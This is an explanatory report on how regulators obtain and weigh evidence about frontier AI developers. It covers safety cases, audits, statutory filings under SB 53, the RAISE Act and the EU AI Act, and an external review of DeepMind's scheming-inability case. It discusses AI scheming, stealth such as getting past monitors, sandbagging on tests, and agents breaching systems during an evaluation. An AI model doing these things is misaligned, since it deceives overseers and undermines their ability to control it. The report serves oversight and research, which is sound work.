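# Evidence for overseeing AI developers: safety cases, audits and compelled internal documents

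## What a regulator can ask to see, and how the materials differ

Governments and other outsiders oversee AI developers by checking how they handle the dangers their systems create. Most of this oversight concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. The dangers include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, theft of the model, and behaviour its developer did not intend. A regulator, meaning any public authority that supervises these companies, can observe little of this directly, so it works from documents, most of which come from the companies.

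Regulators depended on firms for information long before AI. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) observes that the firm that makes a product is often the best source on its risks and on what it would cost to reduce them. The firm has every reason to share information that flatters it, but the regulator also needs information the firm would rather withhold. The article opens with a 1950 US Supreme Court decision about the power to get information from the people best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so". Regulators in other fields use such powers routinely, as when inspectors enter drug factories or tax authorities read company accounts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that governments in those fields had first decided what firms must do, and therefore what officials may ask to see, but were still working out whether and how to regulate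 AI.

AI developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and training a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the work. Companies have some good reasons to withhold details, such as security and trade secrets, but secrecy can also hide practices they would not want to defend. They also have a commercial reason to want their safety work to look finished, since delaying a release for more testing can lose them market share. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, conclude that the companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, do most of the checking of safety claims.

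A regulator may not know what to ask for, because it cannot find out on its own which systems a company runs internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that results. A law may cover only companies whose models pass some threshold of size or capability, but the regulator cannot demand the facts that would prove a company is covered until it has established that the law applies. The developer also does not hold all the relevant information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates upstream information, about how a developer built a model, from downstream information, about what happens when organisations use it. Much of the downstream information sits with those organisations, and often nobody collects it.

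### Five families of evidence

Developers publish a good deal of material voluntarily. A system card, published with a model, gives its test results and describes its safeguards. A risk report assesses the risk from the developer's models and safeguards. It may contain a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer's safety framework underlies these documents and is its standing policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models.

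A statutory filing is a document that a developer writes itself and must by law publish or send to an authority. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes, for example, that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A document that developers publish voluntarily, such as a system card, becomes a statutory filing once a law requires it.

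In an external review, an outside body assesses a developer's claims on terms the developer has agreed to. An audit is an external review against a stated standard, with defined access to non-public material. Much of the literature uses "audit" more loosely, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts a company's reviews of itself as audits. The narrower sense is more useful to a regulator because it distinguishes an inspection of records against a rule from a few weeks of outside testing with no agreed standard.

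Compelled production means handing over existing documents or answers under a legal order, with a penalty for refusal or falsehood. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can formally demand documents and answers through a request for information (RFI). In the United States, an agency can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), an order for documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit begins. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU Act also lets authorities demand datasets and, on certain conditions, source code.

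The remaining materials come from lawsuits. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents and sworn testimony. Some of this material ends up in public court files, where a regulator can read it without being a party to the case. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a problem in which a claimant must justify a request for evidence but needs that evidence to do so. Companies may also withhold certain communications, chiefly those seeking or giving legal advice, under a legal right called privilege. They can usually assert privilege against a regulator's order as well.

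### Five questions to ask of any document

The materials differ in who wrote them and for whom. A test engineer writes to a colleague to fix something, but drafts a paragraph for a system card with customers, journalists and the company's lawyers in mind. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors cannot make good use of internal documents unless they know who is responsible for what, how staff produce the documents, and what incentives the writers faced.

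Materials differ in whether they were written at the time or afterwards. A contemporaneous record is made when the event or decision happens, not written later for an outside reader. Its advantage is that the writer did not yet know how things would turn out. A later account may be honest and still be tidier than the events. However, people writing in haste can also be wrong, joking or missing some of the facts.

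These materials differ in who chose what to include. Suppose a company runs ten tests, passes eight and publishes only those eight. Every figure may be correct, but a reader will still think the system safer than it is. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when what the evidence shows affects whether it is included. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that voluntary transparency can mislead in this way. They propose giving authorities the full text of safety documents and the public redacted versions. Redaction, the removal of passages before others see a document, is also a form of selection, so the public and the authorities would have different evidence from the same report.

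A penalty for false statements gives the reader some reason to believe a statement, provided somebody might discover the falsehood. It does less to prevent omissions, unless the rule also requires completeness. For old internal documents, the penalty usually doesn't cover the accuracy of the contents. A company that forges or hides a chat message when legally ordered to produce it risks punishment, but the employee who wrote the message two years earlier was not under oath, and normally nobody is punished for an error in it.

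Checking a developer's evidence takes more than permission to see it. Cen and colleagues list expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure as needs, alongside access to models, data, documentation and logs. A reviewer may have test results but no means of rerunning the tests. Mistakes are also easier to check for than lies. Brundage and colleagues expect less intensive audits to catch some honest errors but think they are less likely to detect deliberate deception.

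The table sets out the usual answers for each family. Individual documents depart from them.

| Family | Who wrote it, and for whom | At the time or afterwards | Who chose what to include | What follows if it is false | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publications | Company staff, for customers, investors, officials and the public | Afterwards, often for a release | The company | Loss of reputation; perhaps a claim under general law on deceptive statements | Outsiders can test a released model, but not the internal record behind the text |
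| Statutory filings | Company staff, for an authority or the public | Afterwards, on a date or after an event that the law fixes | The company, within topics the law lists | Whatever penalties the law provides | The authority, so far as it can demand the underlying records |
| External reviews and audits | Outside reviewers, for the company and sometimes the public | Report afterwards; the records under review may be older | Company and reviewer, under their agreement | The reviewer's reputation suffers; any contractual or professional penalties | The reviewer, within the agreed access; readers of the report mostly cannot |
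| Compelled production | Documents: staff, mostly for each other. Answers: the company and its lawyers, for the authority | Documents often at the time; answers afterwards | The authority words the order; the company searches and claims privilege | Legal penalties for false answers or tampering | The authority, by comparing documents with answers and asking again |
| Lawsuit documents and testimony | Documents: staff, mostly for each other. Testimony: witnesses, for the court | Documents often at the time; testimony afterwards | Opposing lawyers ask, the company searches, and both sides choose what to file | Court sanctions for tampering; prosecution for lying under oath | The opposing side, with experts and questioning; the public sees only what reaches the open file |

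### Safety, procedure and knowledge

The value of this evidence depends on whether the regulator wants to know, for example, if the system is safe, if the company followed its own procedures, or what the company's managers knew when they made their decisions. People often confuse these questions, but evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

Whether a system is safe depends on facts outside the company's files: what the model can do, who will have access to it, and how well the safeguards hold. Buhl and colleagues insist that in a safety case the developer must argue that the system is safe enough, and that a list of the good practices it followed does not suffice. For judging safety, test results and the chance to repeat them matter most, and managers' private opinions matter much less, except as a hint about where to test.

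*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which cover whether a company did what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which cover whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. The two can reach different results, since a company can follow a weak framework fully and still release something dangerous, or skip a required sign-off on a model that turns out to be harmless. To assess compliance, a regulator has to compare the framework's requirements with dated records of what the company did. Policy papers are a poor substitute for those records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that organisation charts, board minutes and governance frameworks are evidence of what a company intends, not of how it behaves.

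What managers knew matters for assigning blame, setting penalties that depend on intent or carelessness, and deciding how far to trust the company's next assurance. A technical report may be of little help here, even if all of it is true, because it doesn't have to show who read which result or when. Messages between the people involved and their answers under oath are better evidence.

### An invented release decision

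A hypothetical company is about to release a model. Its safety framework says the company must add safeguards before release if the model succeeds in more than 20 of 100 runs of a hacking test. On Monday the test team gives the model four hours per run, and it succeeds in 23. The team's leader thinks few attackers would spend that long, cuts the limit to two hours and repeats the test on Wednesday. This time the model succeeds in 17.

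On Thursday three engineers argue about it in a chat thread. One writes that a determined attacker would wait four hours. Another replies that the framework sets no time limit, so either run will do. The head of safety writes in the thread that she has seen both results and will raise the matter with the chief executive. She phones him on Friday, and they talk for ten minutes without either taking notes. The company releases the model the following week without the extra safeguards, and its system card gives the result as 17 successes in 100, below the threshold of 20.

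So the records of the decision are a system card, a test log and a chat thread, and there was also a conversation that nobody recorded. The figure in the card is correct, but someone who read only the card would conclude that the model passed and would have no reason to suspect an earlier run.

The log records both runs, with their dates and time limits. That is a large improvement, though it does not settle whether the model is safe. If the model's true success rate were exactly 20 per cent, the number of successes in 100 attempts would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so results of 17 and 23 would both be unremarkable. Neither run shows whether the model's true success rate under that run's time limit is above or below the threshold. More runs would help to establish that, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show how much harm a successful attack would do.

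To assess procedure, a reviewer has to read the log alongside the framework, which contains nothing about time limits. A compliance reviewer might find no clear breach, but an adequacy reviewer would probably call the rule badly drafted, because a team can get under the threshold by shortening the test. The log also doesn't include the leader's reason for changing the limit. The chat thread may include it, or at least the reason people gave each other that week.

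The thread is the best evidence of what people knew. It shows that the head of safety received both results and the objection before the release, but not what she passed on to the chief executive.

Which of these records a regulator sees depends on how it obtains them. The card is public. A statutory filing might mention both runs or only the later one, depending on what the law requires and how the company interprets it. An outside reviewer would see the log if the agreement with the company covered it, and might then run the test again at four hours. An order for "all test results" should cover the log but could miss the thread. An order for communications about the release should cover the thread, if the company still has it. If the head of safety had instead written to a company lawyer for advice, the company might have claimed privilege over that message.

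The telephone call need not have been made in bad faith. People call each other because it is quick, although Casper and colleagues also cite common legal advice to companies against putting dangers in writing. Either way, an order for existing documents cannot produce notes that nobody took. An authority with the power to take testimony, or an opposing lawyer in a lawsuit, could question them both under oath about what she told him. But they might remember it differently, and by then both would know how the release had turned out.

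## Published safety cases and risk reports: how the argument is built and what it leaves out

Unlike a system card, which may give a test result without explanation, a safety case has to explain why the result makes the system safe enough to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. Buhl and colleagues present safety cases as one way for AI developers to justify both developing and deploying a system. They count training and fine-tuning as development, so the question of safety can arise long before there is a product to release.

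### From the top claim down to the evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim, a statement that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Its authors split this into sub-claims that should together establish it, and keep splitting until each claim is narrow enough to support with a test result or other evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies an example whose top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting sub-claims are that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

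Splitting a claim into sub-claims assumes that the sub-claims together establish the whole claim. Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer by itself, carries out a conventional attack that nobody asked for. No human attacker has had any help and the attack is not novel, so both sub-claims could be true and the top claim false. A safety case should therefore include an argument that its list of sub-claims is complete, along with its assumptions about the system's users, tools and safeguards. Linking the evidence to the lowest claims requires further assumptions. A model's failure in fifty hacking exercises supports a claim about real attacks only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers got the model to do its best.

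In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason that would undermine one of these steps. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, such as a report that criminals have already used the model in a serious attack. Others remove support for a claim without showing that it is false. If the testers forgot to give the model a tool that any real attacker would have, the model may still be harmless, but its failures in the exercises are only weak evidence of that. The developer can respond by gathering more evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. If doubt remains, the developer should estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

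Developers can also argue in different ways that a system is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot cause a given harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the harm but relies on safeguards to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but would not. Inability arguments are probably the easiest to test, but they stop holding as models become more capable.

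### How small doubts add up

Most top claims are yes-or-no statements that nobody can be certain of. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of the hacking case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each to be 95 per cent sure of the whole. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply. With the same probability p for each, p⁷ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.993. A slightly more cautious method adds up the doubts instead, so 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, which also gives p ≈ 0.993. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of each component would be only about 70 per cent sure of the fragment, since 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. A full case has many more components, and with fifty the developer would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each.

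The authors doubt that developers can be this sure about uncertain future events. They add that the calculation applies only when every component is necessary. Separate arguments for the same claim increase confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

These probabilities are estimates, and people's estimates vary. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried using language models in place of a panel of human experts so that others could repeat the exercise, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. They conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, although trying to can improve a safety case. A developer may do better to claim less, because it is easier to show that the chance of hacking losses above a stated sum is below a stated percentage than to show that there is no cyber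 risk. A regulator would also learn more from the figure.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an unusually explicit safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had such aims. This is called an inability argument. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model was free of such aims, which would have been much harder.

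The argument has four main steps:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as good at stealth, meaning acting without its overseers noticing, as the most skilled humans. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, and AI systems would face comparable oversight.
- It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people are running it, and being able to use that knowledge. DeepMind cited expert consensus for this step.
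- Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on tests of stealth, so it does not have the stealth of the most skilled humans.
- It failed tests of situational awareness, so it does not have enough of that either.

If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind therefore had two arguments for its conclusion, one about each ability, and needed only one to hold. In principle this is stronger than relying on a single argument, but much of the advantage disappears if the same mistake could undermine both.

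The tests used proxy tasks, which stand in for behaviour DeepMind could not observe directly. Five evaluations tested stealth, including covering up an action and getting past an automatic monitor, and eleven tested situational awareness. DeepMind released the evaluations for others to use and listed several reasons its own argument might fail.

### The external review of April 2026

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment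 on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the team, had developed with John Rushby. Its goal is a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not agree too early. They then examined the scope and logic of the case, drew up their own description of the system and worked out how it might cause harm. Two of them took one branch of the argument each, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also weighed the test evidence and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. The team did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

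Many of the problems were visible on the first reading. The reviewers spent much of the remaining time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not supplied. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

DeepMind had not defined severe harm. In another paper, its researchers had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess the claim without knowing how much harm it ruled out, so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found that the top claim was broader than the argument for it. In its diagram of the case, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the text dealt only with harm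 through scheming, and the abstract used the softer phrase "almost certainly incapable".

DeepMind also supplied no model of the system, meaning a description of the parts on which safety depends. The reviewers drew up one with eleven components, including the software that assembles the AI model's instructions, its memory, the tools it can use, the monitors that watch it and the people who can stop it. DeepMind tested only the language model itself. A language model that shows little situational awareness when tested alone might show more if it had a memory of its earlier work, or instructions that happen to describe where it is running.

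The case applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not explain which staff would use the model or for what. The phrase could have meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and services such as Search and Android. The reviewers needed to know this to judge how far the effects of a failure might spread. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but set no measurable conditions under which it would lapse. During those months, developers would be working to improve planning and other useful abilities that stealth depends on.

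In established industries, a safety case comes with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, why and how badly, and sets targets for reducing each risk. DeepMind described three kinds of sabotage in prose but published no such analysis. The reviewers themselves worked out some ways harm could occur. In one, an employee gives an AI agent too many permissions in a badly isolated test environment, and the agent reaches real systems without having to deceive anyone. They judged this moderately plausible after discussing it, but had no data on how often such mistakes occur. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

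### The comparison with human employees

The stealth route depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no threat models, worked examples or case studies in the paper, only a short passage comparing AI systems with employees, which they called an intuitive analogy. The analogy holds only if ordinary oversight really has prevented severe harm by insiders, if companies will watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch staff, and if AI systems and staff are alike in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself had raised doubts about the last two conditions, because AI systems can act faster than people and produce more work than anyone can review, and companies may save money by checking less of it.

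The reviewers offered two counter-examples to the first condition. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody in either case had to hide anything. The people responsible had access to an important system, and the ordinary checks did not catch the mistake.

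Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it does not count as severe harm by their definition. CrowdStrike is a better example, because the reviewers put its cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, though the figure in the headline of the article they cite is "up to £2.3bn". A single example is enough to refute DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, even if DeepMind answers that these were accidents and that its argument was about deliberate scheming. A misaligned model that could pass off a harmful change as routine work might not need exceptional stealth.

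The reviewers also mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions. This is arguably a better example, because the concealment was deliberate and the loss was far above their threshold. Whether it disproves DeepMind's premise depends on how skilled the trader was at hiding his trades, and DeepMind had no precise definition of top human-level stealth to judge him against.

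The reviewers noticed that an inability argument that relies on oversight is also partly a control argument. Tests of the model cannot settle the control part, so DeepMind would have needed evidence about how well its monitors and human reviewers work in practice.

The situational awareness route had a similar weakness. DeepMind cited two sources for expert consensus, but neither establishes how much situational awareness severe harm requires. One describes how a model might deceive its overseers. Part of the other discusses failures that need no situational awareness, and DeepMind did not mention that part. The omission would matter less if DeepMind had limited its top claim to scheming.

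### What the tests support

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a model that lacks some ability fails a test 95 per cent of the time, and a model that has the ability fails 60 per cent of the time because the test is awkward or the model lacks the right tools. If the model fails, someone who thought both equally likely before the test should be about 61 per cent sure that the ability is missing, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61. If capable models failed only 5 per cent of the time, the same result would justify 95 per cent confidence.

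The reviewers published verbal ratings instead of probabilities, which they thought would be too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities DeepMind measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Only two of the five stealth evaluations provided much support. Two others provided slight evidence to the contrary, including one in which models changed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven situational awareness evaluations, because nine were versions of one problem in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a setting.

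Some of these weaknesses affect both routes. All the tests examined the language model without most of the software that would surround it in use. DeepMind also acknowledged that it could not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise a test might hide both that awareness and its capacity for stealth. The two routes are therefore not independent, so having both adds less confidence than it first seems to.

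In one of the counter-cases, the reviewers go further and argue that behavioural tests alone can never be enough where severe harm is possible. Safety engineers in such fields typically aim for a probability of failure of about one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no method that can establish this from a system's outputs alone. The arithmetic supports them, since testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. It is less clear that one in a billion is the right target for an AI model used inside one company, but DeepMind had set no target of its own, so the reviewers had nothing else to measure the evidence against.

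Another counter-case concerns the organisation around the model. Test results apply only to the version tested, and developers keep changing their models. The test software may contain errors, and managers under commercial pressure may relax the oversight on which the argument depends. Aviation and nuclear power companies must show that they control these risks, as well as that their products passed the tests. For a regulator this is a large gap, because the missing evidence is change logs, approval records and staffing decisions, which developers rarely publish.

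The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, cites the case and reports that the model had not reached an alert threshold. But a later version of DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, so some of their criticisms are too harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. In that event, though, citing it in the model card would give readers too much reassurance.

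### Authors who look for support

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the system. Their task is to explain why it is safe, so even honest writers are likely to look harder for evidence that supports this conclusion than for evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this. She recommends trying to show that a system is unsafe, and the DeepMind reviewers followed her advice.

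The best-known failed safety case was for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister appointed by the British government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that careful work would have identified the hazard and prevented the loss. Those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe.

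AI developers don't have thirty years of service to point to, but commercial pressure gives them another reason to expect a favourable answer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend giving challengers from both inside and outside the company the explicit task of finding flaws. The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser. An outsider helps only if they actually look for faults and have enough information to find them.

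DeepMind's case is a useful test of this objection because DeepMind published reasons to doubt it. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and note that DeepMind had already raised 10 of them. DeepMind had looked for problems mostly within its own framing of the question. Its doubts were mostly about whether its tests were good enough and whether companies would oversee AI systems as closely as people. The reviewers added more fundamental doubts: the top claim was too broad, the surrounding software could supply abilities that the model lacked, and experts had not agreed on how much situational awareness was dangerous. DeepMind also kept its conclusion without estimating the risk from the doubts it had admitted.

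People who set out to find faults are also biased, and they can nearly always find something. The reviewers' complaints about notation, for instance, matter less than the CrowdStrike example. A long list of defeaters does not show that a system is dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which defeaters could change the conclusion and ask the developer to respond to those.

Outsiders can attack an argument in this way only if the developer publishes it, which is a good reply to the objection about bias. The reviewers could look for a counter-example to the claim about human oversight because DeepMind had stated it as a separate step. If DeepMind had published only the test scores and a conclusion that the risk was low, critics would first have had to guess what connected them. The reviewers credit DeepMind for publishing its argument and worry that criticism might discourage other developers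 from doing the same. They suggest listing the company, not individual employees, as the author of a safety case, partly because people find personal criticism uncomfortable.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that authors would think about risk instead of assuming safety. Some AI developers already publish similar documents, such as Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed. Changing the name does not remove the author's incentives. Readers of a risk report, like readers of a safety case, need to know which version of the model it covers, who will use the model and for what, and what evidence would change the conclusion.

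If a developer keeps some of this evidence private, the DeepMind reviewers recommend that it at least disclose that the evidence exists, explain which step it supports and show it to trusted reviewers. A regulator would then know what to request. If the developer leaves the evidence out without saying so, readers cannot tell whether it is confidential or was never produced.

### OpenAI's plans for training runs

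Safety cases for AI have mostly concerned finished models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed using them earlier, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for good results. The model may act on real computer systems during training, so it can cause harm before anyone has decided to release it. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

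The accompanying guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends checking training data, isolating models more securely, and monitoring them with a system that can pause a run automatically. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, which is relevant to sandbagging, and to keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, which would be valuable to an investigator. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment.

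These practices could serve as evidence in a safety case, but a list of them is not an argument that a particular run is safe enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that he was unsure whether OpenAI's approach would be enough, but that it would be far ahead of current practice if the company fully carried it out.

By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's governance, so outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to publish about its reasoning.

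Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits. The company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It would set common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals, and cited the cost of its own pause in September. Common standards would also make developers' safety cases easier to compare. But perplexity doesn't measure whether people can monitor what a model does, so a developer would need separate evidence of that.

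## Reports that developers must file by law

DeepMind could leave "severe harm" undefined in its safety case because no law required it to publish one. When a law requires a report, the company still runs the tests and writes the document, but the law sets the topics, the deadline and the penalty for omissions.

As of December 2026, two reporting regimes for frontier developers are in force. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gave August 2026 as the date when the European Commission would begin enforcing the EU duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies are preparing for it but do not yet have to report under it.

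### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the section that contains the main duties.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company chooses the thresholds and decides how much risk to accept, but it must follow its framework and can face a penalty if it does not. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version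 and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control.

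A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that includes all the required information satisfies the requirement, so a company can meet it with a document it would probably have published anyway.

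Other reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it.

The public sees neither the summaries nor the incident reports, because the incident-reporting section, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, exempts both from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns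 allow and keep the full text for five years, so an authority with the power to demand it would know that it exists.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states now use the same size thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The frameworks they require are not quite identical, although the firm says they are. The New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while a Californian framework need only describe how the company "approaches" it. Kodama and Chen read New York's requirement as more demanding. The difference could matter if an official wants to reject a vague framework.

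Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. They must identify their main owners, name people to answer official questions and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have registered.

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the registration portal is already open, and the department wants summaries of internal-use assessments within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The summary for the first quarter of 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April. A company that prefers another schedule will need the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state which schedule it has chosen.

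The office may make rules that require further reports, so it could ask for more detail without new legislation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with the office to review companies' frameworks. An Illinois law that also takes effect in 2027 imposes similar duties and adds independent audits.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

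The EU's safety duties apply to models deployed there and start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can exempt a company. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

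Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on a model's training, testing and evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Under the Code, a company also writes a safety and security framework and, when it puts a model on the market, a detailed model report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing or evaluating other models. California's transparency report has no equivalent requirement. The company must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the company decides which changes are material.

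### What counts as an incident

The regimes also differ in how quickly companies must report incidents and how much they must explain.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
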